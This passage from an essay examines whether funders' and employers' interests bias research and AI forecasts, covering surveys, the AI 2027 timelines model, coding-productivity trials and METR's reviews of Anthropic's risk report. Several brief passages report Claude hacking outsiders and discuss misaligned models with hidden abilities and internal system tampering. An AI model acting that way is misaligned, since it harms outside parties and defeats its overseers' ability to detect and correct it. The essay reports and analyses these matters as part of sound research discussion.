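Working for one side does not always change the final judgment. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, randomly assigned 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany to act as experts for the defense, the court or a lawyer supporting the prosecution. The groups' ratings of a child's testimony did not differ significantly, but the defense group emphasized evidence against the testimony more than the prosecution group did. As mock experts in an online study, the participants had less reason to please a client than a professional who hopes to be hired again.

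Self-selection also occurs among forensic psychologists. Neal asked 206 of them who they would work for in death penalty cases. Eighteen would work for the defense but not for the prosecution, and they opposed the death penalty more strongly than the 140 who would work for either side or the court. None would work for the prosecution but not the defense. The survey measured stated willingness rather than actual work, and most respondents would take any client, so self-selection probably explains only part of experts' partisanship.

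Evidence from changing who pays is almost as strong. In the Indian state of Gujarat, polluting factories must hire private auditors to measure their emissions. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this system for a random half of 473 factories. Auditors for those factories were assigned at random and received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent inspectors rechecked some of their readings, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on accuracy.

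Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The reform cut such false reports by about 80%. Auditors in the reformed group also reported higher pollution. This held when Duflo and colleagues compared the same auditor's work in both groups, so differences in who did the audits don't explain the change. The team could show that the old reports were biased, and not just different, by checking them against inspectors' independent readings. But the reform combined four changes, so the experiment can't show how much the source of the money mattered by itself. Measuring pollution is also more routine than most research.

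The switch at Standard and Poor's is weaker evidence, because nobody chose its timing at random.

Oostrom's comparison of trials of the same drugs paid for by different funders points mainly to selective publication. But a sponsor could also have chosen researchers whose methods favored its drug in ways the data didn't record.

Studies that measure researchers' views early are better at ruling out reverse causation than at showing that those views influenced the results. Jelveh and colleagues still found an association between economists' politics and their estimates when they used only each economist's early papers, but the economists may have chosen methods that matched what they already believed. If journals publish only significant results, for example, an economist who expects a large effect has a reason to choose a method that is good at detecting one. Editors' politics are a less likely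 explanation, because in an earlier version of the study, a journal's political language changed little when its editors' politics changed. Borjas and Breznau used attitudes recorded before the analysis, but their result depends on a disputed choice about how to code the teams' disciplines.

Following researchers who change employers would be a good test, because their results should change after the move if employers influence them, but not if employers only select whom to hire. There is little evidence of this kind. Fabo and colleagues tracked central bank researchers' careers, but they related each researcher's estimates to later promotions rather than comparing estimates before and after a move. If banks do promote people who report large effects, ambitious researchers may adjust their work, or those who honestly find large effects may be promoted more often.

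### Why the difference matters

Industry scientists often resent the suggestion that their work is suspect. Holman and Bruner quote three who call it irrational on the grounds that scientists in industry, government and universities have the same training and ethics. That is a fair reply to a charge of corruption, but selecting who produces research can bias the results even if everyone is equally honest, so a reader can doubt a body of research without accusing anyone.

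Integrity rules mostly address influence and the suppression of results. The guidance that Holman and Bruner examined recommends protecting whistle-blowers, guaranteeing freedom to publish, seeking varied funding and arranging independent oversight. These measures would not have stopped companies from favoring researchers who measured arrhythmias, because there was no misconduct to report, critics of the method already attended the conferences, and a regulator already oversaw the process.

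Someone who reads the whole literature can be misled either way. In the example of the 400 researchers, suppose the company had instead picked 100 people at random and influenced each of them to report estimates 1.27 standard deviations too high. With three studies from each funded researcher and one from each of the others, the errors would be:

| | Average of all new studies | Average with each researcher counted once |
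|---|---|---|
| Selection of the top quarter | +0.42 | 0 |
| Influence on a random quarter | +0.64 | +0.32 |

Counting each researcher once, rather than each result, removes all of the error if sponsors only select whom to fund, but only half of it if they change what researchers find. Even in the first case, the correction fails once newcomers have learned the funded researchers' methods, because those methods are then overrepresented among researchers as well as among results.

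Countering selection requires changing who gets resources, and more public money may not be enough. In one version of Holman and Bruner's simulation, a public agency supported anyone who ran more than 75 trials. A researcher who ran 60 trials without company money and 20 more with it would qualify, but an equally able colleague who had no company money would not. The agency therefore added to the company's bias. It improved the outcome when it ignored company-funded trials in choosing whom to support. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto doubt that a real agency could do this reliably, because researchers' disclosures are often incomplete.

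They suggest awarding some grants by lottery, usually among proposals that have passed a quality check. In their simulations, a funder that chose scientists at random made it harder for the company to mislead the community. They did not test a merit-based funder in the same model. The benefit also depends on the average scientist's method favoring the truth. If most methods in a field favor the wrong answer, a lottery would mostly fund research that repeats the error.

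## Whether AI forecasts differ by who makes them

Researchers can ask people with different employers the same questions about AI, but they can't easily change who employs a forecaster, the way Duflo and colleagues changed who paid pollution auditors in Gujarat.

Early comparisons relied on whatever predictions people had published. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found little difference between experts and non-experts. Both groups commonly predicted that it would arrive 15 to 25 years from the time of writing. AI Impacts later divided the experts more finely and found a gap of about two decades between the predictions of AGI researchers and those of other AI researchers. Whether forecasts appear to differ by author can therefore depend on how an analyst groups the authors. The predictions also came from different decades and used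 different definitions, which may explain some of the differences.

### Five groups and one questionnaire

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, gave the same questionnaire to 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments) and 401 members of the American public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average.

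Participants gave probabilities for three scenarios of what AI could do by the end of 2030. Under slow progress, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. Under moderate progress, it can do almost all of those that take five days. Under rapid progress, it surpasses humans at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. Participants then forecast the US economy, overall and under each scenario.

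In most of their results, Karger and colleagues combine the company employees and policy researchers as "AI experts". Apart from the first row, the table gives medians:

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress (middle half of answers) | 7–20% | 5–20% | 5–15% | 5–25% |
| Annual GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| The same, if progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
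| Annual GDP growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| The same, if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Labor force participation, 2030 | 61.0% | 61.1% | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| Labor force participation, 2050 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
| The same, if progress is rapid | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

Labor force participation, the share of adults who work or are looking for work, was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

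Karger and colleagues conclude that forecasts differ less between groups than within them. For growth up to 2029 under rapid progress, for example, the group medians differ by at most 0.4 percentage points, while the middle half of the economists' forecasts runs from 2.9% to 4.5%. The average probability given to rapid progress ranges from 12.6% among superforecasters to 18.1% among the public, with economists at 14.0%.

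The conclusion is less convincing for the late 2040s. If progress is rapid, AI experts expect annual growth 1.8 percentage points higher than economists do. They also expect higher unemployment in 2050 (8%, compared with the economists' 6%) and a smaller share of output going to labor. A wish to promote AI might explain the higher growth forecast, but it would not obviously explain the more pessimistic forecasts for workers.

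Several features of the survey could have made the groups look more alike than they are. The questionnaire displayed historical data prominently, which may have drawn everyone toward past growth rates. Only about 3% of the experts contacted completed the survey, and people with extreme views may have been less willing to spend eight hours on it. Combining company employees with policy researchers could also hide differences between them. With only 27 company employees, the survey can't rule out a moderate effect of who makes the forecast.

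Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funded the study. The foundation also supports work on the risks of advanced AI and had earlier published a report on whether AI could push annual growth to around 30%. No group's median forecast came close to that figure, even under rapid progress, so the headline result does not lean toward the possibility the funder had explored.

### What the forecasters disagree about

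The economist Tom Cunningham had argued that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this with a variance decomposition, which divides the total spread in a set of forecasts into parts with different sources. They fitted a probability distribution to each person's answers, pooled the distributions, and measured how much of the spread concerned which scenario would happen and how much concerned what the economy would do within a scenario. They then divided each part again, into uncertainty in each person's own mind and differences between people. For economists' forecasts of GDP growth up to 2029, the shares were:

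| | Each forecaster's own uncertainty | Disagreement between forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Which scenario happens | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Most of the spread comes from uncertainty that individual economists report in their own forecasts. About 98% of the disagreement between economists is about how the economy would perform in a given scenario.

Economists' growth forecasts can differ more when they disagree about growth with and without rapid AI progress than when they disagree about how likely that progress is. Suppose two economists agree that rapid progress would raise growth from 2.5% to 3.5%, but one gives it a 10% chance and the other 30%. Their overall forecasts are 2.6% and 2.8%, a gap of 0.2 percentage points. Now suppose both give it a 20% chance, but one expects growth of 2% without rapid progress and 3% with it, while the other expects 3%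 and 4%. Their overall forecasts are 2.2% and 3.2%, a gap of 1 percentage point.

The result depends on the economists' belief that even rapid AI progress would add only about a point to growth. If the first two economists had expected it to raise growth to 20%, their disagreement about AI would have put their overall forecasts far apart, at 4.25% and 7.75%. So Cunningham could be right about people who expect explosive growth, even if he is wrong about most economists.

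The decomposition may also count some disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. Two people may both assume rapid progress, but one may picture systems that barely meet the description and the other systems far beyond it. The decomposition also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, although economists disagreed widely about the chance of slow progress (the middle half of their answers ran from 17% to 60%). This probably matters little for growth up to 2029, because the economists' median forecast was only 0.6 points higher under moderate than under slow progress.

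### The panel's dates for AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute, where several of the study's researchers work, also runs a panel that answers new questions about AI every month. In its April and May 2026 survey, the median expert put the arrival of AGI at 2050 and the median superforecaster put it at 2047 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*).

The definition behind these dates is demanding. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labor. More than half of the panel also has to agree that such a system exists. Someone could expect AI to take over most office work in the 2030s and still answer 2050, because they expect it to fall short of this standard in a few occupations until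 then.

The dates are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median member of each group considered 80% likely. An expert who held both median views would give AGI about a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5).

Whether experts or superforecasters expect faster AI progress depends on the question. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported that the two groups usually gave similar forecasts, and that when they differed, experts tended to expect more progress. By spring 2026, superforecasters had an earlier median date for AGI than experts did. They also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

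Superforecasters changed their minds more than experts or the public did. In 2025 and 2026, panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, experts' from 7.86 to 8.06 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. The gap between superforecasters and experts roughly halved in nine months. If the gap had come only from fixed differences in temperament or interest, new evidence should not have narrowed it so quickly.

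### Anthropic's staff and the American public

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, found a much larger gap in a survey. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults (an odds ratio of about 16). Over half of those staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

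Employees of an AI company have an interest in its success, but they also have more experience with its products. Of US adults who use AI at work, 26% said it cut the time for a suitable task by at least three quarters, compared with 59% of Anthropic staff. The staff may use the tools more skillfully, do work better suited to AI, or rate the tools too generously. Comparing the staff with programmers elsewhere who use the same tools just as heavily would help separate the effect of experience from that of interest. If the two groups gave nearly the same answers, experience would be the more likely explanation.

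The two groups reasoned similarly about jobs. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the relationship was about equally strong. They disagreed mainly about what AI would be able to do. This result is closer to Cunningham's view than to the finding about economists.

PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the survey, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports that 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff took part. When the researchers put each person's answers into Anthropic's own economic model, the median implied growth rate for 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the staff.

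In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the public's median forecast for average growth up to 2029 was only 2.4%. The two samples answered at different times and about slightly different periods, but these differences probably don't explain a gap of three points. People asked for a growth rate can allow for slow adoption and anything else that might hold the economy back, whereas the model has assumptions about these things built in. The choice of method therefore changed the American public's apparent forecast far more than the choice of group changed the forecast in the survey by Karger and colleagues.

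### Whose forecasts came closest

Forecasts of AI progress have begun to come due. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of them. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had done better but were still too slow. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. By Todd's rule of thumb, what they said would happen in six months took six to 18. Some of the forecasts he scored were:

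| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves an open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054 | September 2026 |
| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Most of the panel | AI completes three-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026 | Spring 2026 |
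| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress | The largest AI company reaches $38 billion in annualized revenue in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so the overall verdict favors his earlier view, though he also lists his own misses. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly found that experts and superforecasters had both underestimated progress on earlier benchmarks. In a newer survey by the institute, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026. A model scored 33% soon after the survey closed, but that was five of only 15 problems, so a few problems made a large difference to the score.

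Company leaders look worse under a stricter scoring rule. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one hit among five prominent predictions that had come due by August 2026. Three of the four misses came from the heads of AI companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. Five hand-picked predictions are too few to establish a track record, but the contrast shows how much the scoring rule matters. A leader who predicts six months for something that takes twelve has missed the deadline, but is still far closer than a researcher who predicts 2054 for something that happens in 2026.

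If Todd's ranking is right, the people with the most money at stake made the smallest errors, so a financial stake does not necessarily make a forecast less accurate. Company leaders know about unreleased models and can direct staff and computing power toward the goals they have announced. Their accuracy may come from this knowledge and control rather than from better judgment. If so, their forecasts would be less accurate on matters outside their companies.

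The ranking also comes from a single period, in which AI progressed faster than most people expected. A surprise that affects every forecast favors whichever group leans in its direction, as the recession did in the invented record of a ministry and an institute. If AI had progressed slowly, the same forecasts could have put the company leaders last. Adding questions helps less than it seems to, because benchmark scores, software skills and revenue all tend to rise when AI improves quickly. A period of disappointing progress would be a much better test of whether company leaders are accurate or just consistently optimistic.

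Few of the scored forecasts concern harm, and predicting what AI can do is different from predicting its effects. According to Todd, most forecasters underestimated the technology but correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Someone who had predicted every benchmark score could still overestimate or underestimate how dangerous the systems will be.

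## Interests at work in AI models and scenarios

Knowing who employs a forecaster often isn't enough to tell which answer the forecaster would prefer. An AI company gains from seeming powerful, because investors pay for what its models may soon do. It also gains from seeming safe, because governments are more likely to restrict a dangerous product. A forecast of rapid progress helps the company seem powerful but can make it seem less safe.

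*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an argument over Anthropic's motives that took place around the time the company filed to go public. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety campaigner, listed acts that he thought conflicted with its talk of safety. One was a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed "misconfiguration", rather than misaligned goals, for incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. Anthropic later walked the letter back. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered with a list of safety measures that had cost the company money, and said that one could suggest an ulterior motive for each. If a company's interests can explain whatever it does, it is hard to tell from them which way its forecasts lean.

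Researchers who worry about AI can gain attention and grants from alarming forecasts, and many were worried before they built a model. Their beliefs and career interests favor the same result, as they do for psychotherapists who test the therapy they teach. Their funders often share the worry and may prefer to support people who already agree with them. But a forecast of disaster that fails to come true damages its author's reputation.

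Skeptical academics and other critics also have reputations to protect. Someone who has spent years calling AI overhyped loses standing if AI transforms the economy, and an attack on a famous forecast attracts readers. Campaigners for a pause benefit if the danger looks near, while campaigners against regulation benefit if it looks distant or manageable. Both sides can quote the forecasts that suit them without having to make their own.

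### How much room a model leaves

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's "time horizon". This is the length of the tasks that the model completes about half the time, where length means how long a human expert would take. If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, the time until it reaches some threshold is:

months = doubling time × log₂(threshold / starting horizon)

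Suppose the horizon is 16 hours today, and a forecaster wants to know when AI will be able to do a month's work or a year's work in one task. With these illustrative inputs, the answers in months are:

| Threshold | Horizon doubles every 4 months | Horizon doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 14 | 24 |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 28 | 49 |

The shortest and longest answers are almost three years apart, and past data can roughly support either doubling time. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. The threshold is a judgment, because nobody knows how long a task AI must handle before it can replace a programmer.

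Even the starting point is uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated one model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would reach one work-month in 20 months starting from the bottom of that interval, or in 5 months starting from the top.

A forecaster who wanted an early or a late date could defensibly get it from these inputs, but that doesn't show that any forecaster was biased. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months she considered her forecasts for software much too conservative. An interest in raising alarm would have pushed her toward predicting faster progress.

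### The AI 2027 timelines model

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues said they aimed for predictive accuracy. Its website had almost a million visitors within weeks. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their median dates were somewhat later. The most likely year can come before the median when a forecast has a long tail of later dates.

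The AI 2027 scenario used a model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do the work of a leading company's best engineers faster and more cheaply. titotal (2025), a computational physicist, criticized the model in detail in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. The critique focused on the version that extends the trend in time horizons, the length of tasks AI can complete, using a success rate of 80% rather than 50%. This version starts with a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. One of the two main forecasters set the threshold for a superhuman coder at 1.5 months of work, and the other set it at 10 years.

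The forecasters gave about 40% probability to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.6, and n doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. Before any allowance for AI speeding up research, the waits are:

| Threshold | Doublings needed | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
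| 1.5 months of work | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years of work | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

Raising the threshold 80-fold adds only eight months on the accelerating curve. titotal pointed out that the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months (4.5 / 0.1) even if it starts at a nanosecond. The model also treated the 10% figure as certain, and titotal found little justification for it.

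Another of titotal's complaints was about a graph that the team had publicized. The graph did not come from the model, and it left out the two oldest data points, which fitted the curve badly. To show that the data were compatible with very different forecasts, titotal drew six plausibly defensible curves. Their forecasts for the arrival of superhuman coders ranged from less than a year away to never.

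Eli Lifland, one of the two main forecasters, thanked titotal, paid a $500 reward and agreed to fix several mistakes, but maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Correcting the problems that titotal and another critic had found, along with a few smaller ones, moved his median arrival date in this version of the model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance that they would arrive by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

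Lifland kept the accelerating curve and later thought it deserved more weight. He argued that an AI that beats humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. That is a reason to expect acceleration at some point, but it doesn't establish the 10% figure.

Together, the mistakes had made the date too early, which suited both the team's expectations and the story. Bias would produce that pattern, but so could a few ordinary bugs. The team's later conduct counts against the idea that they simply wanted attention. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, reported that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Their dates have also moved in both directions. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that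 a company would rather keep than its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The influence of forecasters' existing beliefs is harder to rule out. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, acknowledged that its forecasters might have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views when they chose parameters. They had tried to choose them before looking at the results, much like the blind analysis some physicists use, but Lifland had seen the output of one simplified model before setting his.

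In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) went further that November. They all now expect that in 2027 a company will do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human ones, unless someone deliberately slows progress. They also call for a pause in AI development in the same post, so the forecast supports the policy they want. But their main new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had sped up sharply. Even in the group's most aggressive model, the chance of an acceleration that large had been less than 4%.

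titotal also came to the model with firm views, including confidence that AI could not set off an explosion of progress through software alone. That is no reason to dismiss the bugs, which anyone could find in the code. Nor does finding them show that 2027 is the wrong date, since a faulty model can give a roughly correct answer. The case shows a wide opportunity for bias and errors in the convenient direction, but not that an interest caused them.

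### Slow and explosive growth

Estimates of AI's effect on the economy depend heavily on the modeler's assumptions. In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by about 0.7% over ten years. He assumed that companies would find it profitable to automate 4.6% of tasks, and that this would cut the cost of those tasks by about 14.4%. The gain is the product, 0.046 × 0.144, or 0.66%. If he had assumed that AI would automate half of all tasks and halve their cost, the same formula would have given 25%, or about 2.3% a year.

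Models that produce growth of 30% a year also assume that AI can eventually do nearly all tasks, including research. A richer economy can then build more AI workers, who produce more goods and ideas, which pay for still more AI workers. Acemoglu's formula has no such feedback loop because he was asking about a single decade in which he expected limited automation.

Acemoglu's inputs now look too low. He assumed an average saving of 27% in labor costs, but about a quarter of the workplace AI users surveyed by Sacher and colleagues reported far larger time savings on suitable tasks. People may exaggerate such savings, but AI can also do many more tasks than in 2024. Rapid growth has not appeared, but that doesn't refute the models of explosive growth, which predict it only once AI can do nearly everything.

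Acemoglu had criticized optimism about automation for years, and Open Philanthropy's report on explosive growth came from a funder concerned about AI risk. Both had a prior view that matched the assumptions they explored. Those views could have influenced the assumptions, but the match doesn't show that they did, because economists without such views also disagree about how much of the economy AI can take over.

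### Coding productivity and who measures it

In an experiment by researchers from GitHub, its owner Microsoft and MIT, programmers who used GitHub's AI assistant took 56% less time to write a small web server. In a 2025 trial by METR, AI tools made 16 experienced developers 19% slower, although the developers believed the tools had sped them up. The seller's study had the favorable result, but the tasks also differed greatly. GitHub's participants wrote a short program from scratch, while METR's worked on large projects they already knew well, where an assistant is less useful.

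Newer figures also differ widely. According to the AI Futures Project, a later METR study found that AI made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic's staff, surveyed in April 2026, put their own speedup at 4 times on average. METR thinks its figures are too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The AI Futures Project thinks Anthropic's employees probably overestimated their speedup, and METR's first trial shows how wrong such self-estimates can be. The employees also had early access to a stronger model.

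The choice between these figures can decide a forecast. The AI Futures Project's simplest model assumes that the speedup minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median inputs are a speedup of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20 for AI that can replace a company's programmers. Keeping his other inputs and changing only the first gives:

| Speedup today | Source | Months until the speedup is 20 |
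|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | METR study, low end | 44 |
| 1.2 | METR study, high end | 33 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 |
| 4 | Anthropic staff survey | 13 |

METR's most recent work brings its view closer to Anthropic's. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it has historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. These estimates concern overall progress rather than coding speed, so they are not directly comparable with the numbers in the table.

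Outsiders can't fully check METR's estimate of AI R&D acceleration at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers. That may well be true, but the right to redact also lets a company influence what readers can use to judge it. The new AI Futures forecast is based mainly on METR's estimate, which is based on what Anthropic showed METR, so agreement among the three organizations does not amount to three independent pieces of evidence.

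The coding studies show that vendors and independent researchers can report very different numbers. They do not show how much of the difference is due to sponsorship, because nobody has run the same experiment with the same tools under both kinds of funding.

### OpenAI's economic research

The most direct allegation of bias is that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's possible harm to the economy. WIRED reported this in December 2025 in *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. Four anonymous sources told the magazine that this had contributed to at least two departures from the company's economic research team.

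One was Tom Cunningham. Karger and colleagues later tested his explanation for disagreements about AI's economic effects. In his farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reports that he then joined METR.

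OpenAI replied that it had only widened the team's scope, and that the team rigorously analyzes both the benefits of AI and the disruption it causes. An internal memo argued that the company should still talk about hard subjects, but that because OpenAI also deploys AI, people expect it to take responsibility for the outcomes and "build the solutions".

If the sources are right, this is selective publication, as with the unpublished gabapentin trials. Cunningham's farewell message makes the allegation more credible because he wrote it for colleagues when he left in September, before the article appeared. Oostrom could examine unpublished drug trials, but nobody has published a list of the studies OpenAI allegedly held back, so the evidence doesn't establish whether the published record is biased, or by how much.

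### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk estimate

Companies may be inclined to overstate their progress in AI, but they usually have an interest in understating its danger. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, as low. It argued that the company's models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe undetected misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit many kinds of harm. However, the company had also raised one of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low", according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), which we would not expect if it were guided by an interest in seeming safe.

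In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed in October that the risk had been low as of July. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than that alignment training or safeguards had worked. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If the risk was low only because the models lacked ability, it will rise as later models become more capable.

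Nikola Jurkovic was also the other main forecaster behind the AI 2027 timelines model, the one who used the lower threshold. He expected very capable AI so soon that he was not an obvious choice to reassure the public, so his agreement with Anthropic carries some weight. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's check, but Anthropic could have vetoed the review. A company with a veto can bias the public record by blocking unfavorable reviews, even if it changes nothing in the ones that appear. There is no sign that Anthropic did so here.

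METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November, after METR had seen much more internal data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Both reviews found that the company's case did not fully support its conclusion. This gap could reflect an interest in seeming safe or the difficulty of proving that a new technology is safe, and the reviews don't establish how much each contributed.

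METR has its own interests. It needs companies to grant it access, which could encourage mild verdicts. It also depends on supporters, whom it thanks in a June 2026 progress report, and some of them may value findings of danger.

No systematic study seems to have measured whether funding changes the results of AI forecasts, growth models or productivity trials. Such a study would be hard to do with existing models. Oostrom had hundreds of drug trials to compare, but there are only a few detailed models of AI timelines, several are successive versions by the same people, and many rely on METR's measurements. Modelers' beliefs also tend to match their funders', so even a complete list of grants could not separate the effect of funding from that of belief.

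## How far to discount a forecast because of its author

Logic textbooks call it a fallacy to reject a claim because of who made it. If a company's economist points out an arithmetic mistake, the mistake is real no matter who pays the economist.

A forecast is harder to check than arithmetic. Readers see the number and a description of the method, but usually not the model specifications the authors dropped or how hard they looked for errors in a result they liked. An author's interests are evidence about these unseen parts, though they don't prove the number wrong.

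In 2012, doctors debated whether to discount a trial because of its sponsor. Drazen, the editor-in-chief of the New England Journal of Medicine, wrote that a trial's influence on practice should depend on the quality of the information in its full report. *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a post on the journal's own blog, answers that an eight-page article cannot record every decision behind a trial. A trial can look rigorous even if its sponsor chose a weak comparator or replaced the main outcome with a more flattering one. Drazen's rule therefore works only if the report contains what readers need to know.

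### A model of a biased report

A simple model shows how much an author's interests should matter:

report = truth + author's bias + noise

Suppose a reader expects some AI ability to arrive in 10 years, with a standard deviation of 4 years. This is the reader's prior, the estimate before seeing the report. A forecaster then reports 4 years, with noise of 3 years. If all the uncertainties follow bell curves, the reader's best new estimate is:

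estimate = prior + w × (report − average bias − prior)

w = P² / (P² + N² + B²)

P is the standard deviation of the prior, N is the noise, B is the reader's uncertainty about the author's bias, and w is the weight on the report.

| What the reader believes about the author | Weight | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | 16 / 25 = 0.64 | 10 − 0.64 × 6 = 6.2 years |
| Bias of unknown direction (B = 4) | 16 / 41 = 0.39 | 10 − 0.39 × 6 = 7.7 years |
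| The same, but such reports run 2 years early on average | 0.39 | 10 − 0.39 × 4 = 8.4 years |

If a reader knows that an author has an interest but not which way it biases the forecast, the reader has reason to give the report less weight, or even none, but not to believe the opposite. The estimate would rise above 10 years only if the reader had grounds to think that such reports predict dates more than 6 years too early.

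Checking the code and inputs restores some of the forecast's weight. If the check lowers B from 4 years to 2, the weight rises to 0.55 and the estimate becomes 6.7 years.

Agreement among authors with the same interest is weaker evidence than it seems. If ten authors all report 4 years and their biases are unrelated, the estimate drops to 4.8 years. If all ten share one unknown bias, it drops only to 7.1, because averaging their reports reduces the noise but not the bias.

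In the extreme case, the reader has no idea how large a forecast's bias is. Gerber, Green and Kaplan showed in 2004 that researchers combining an experiment with studies that may be biased should give those studies no weight, however many there are, if they know nothing about the bias. *The Illusion of Learning from Observational Data* (Wu, Salazar and colleagues, 2026) builds on this result and shows that researchers can learn about the bias by using the same methods on questions whose true answer they already know. Readers can likewise learn about a forecaster's bias from old forecasts that have come due, as long as the new forecasts are biased in a similar way.

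Most readers have some prior beliefs about an effect and about the bias in research on it, and they can learn from biased research if they state those beliefs. Pepinsky (2018), in *Bias, Learning, and Observational Research*, describes a paper he wrote with Andrew Little, in which they point out that someone with no such beliefs would find no result more surprising than any other.

### Correcting one number by an average gap

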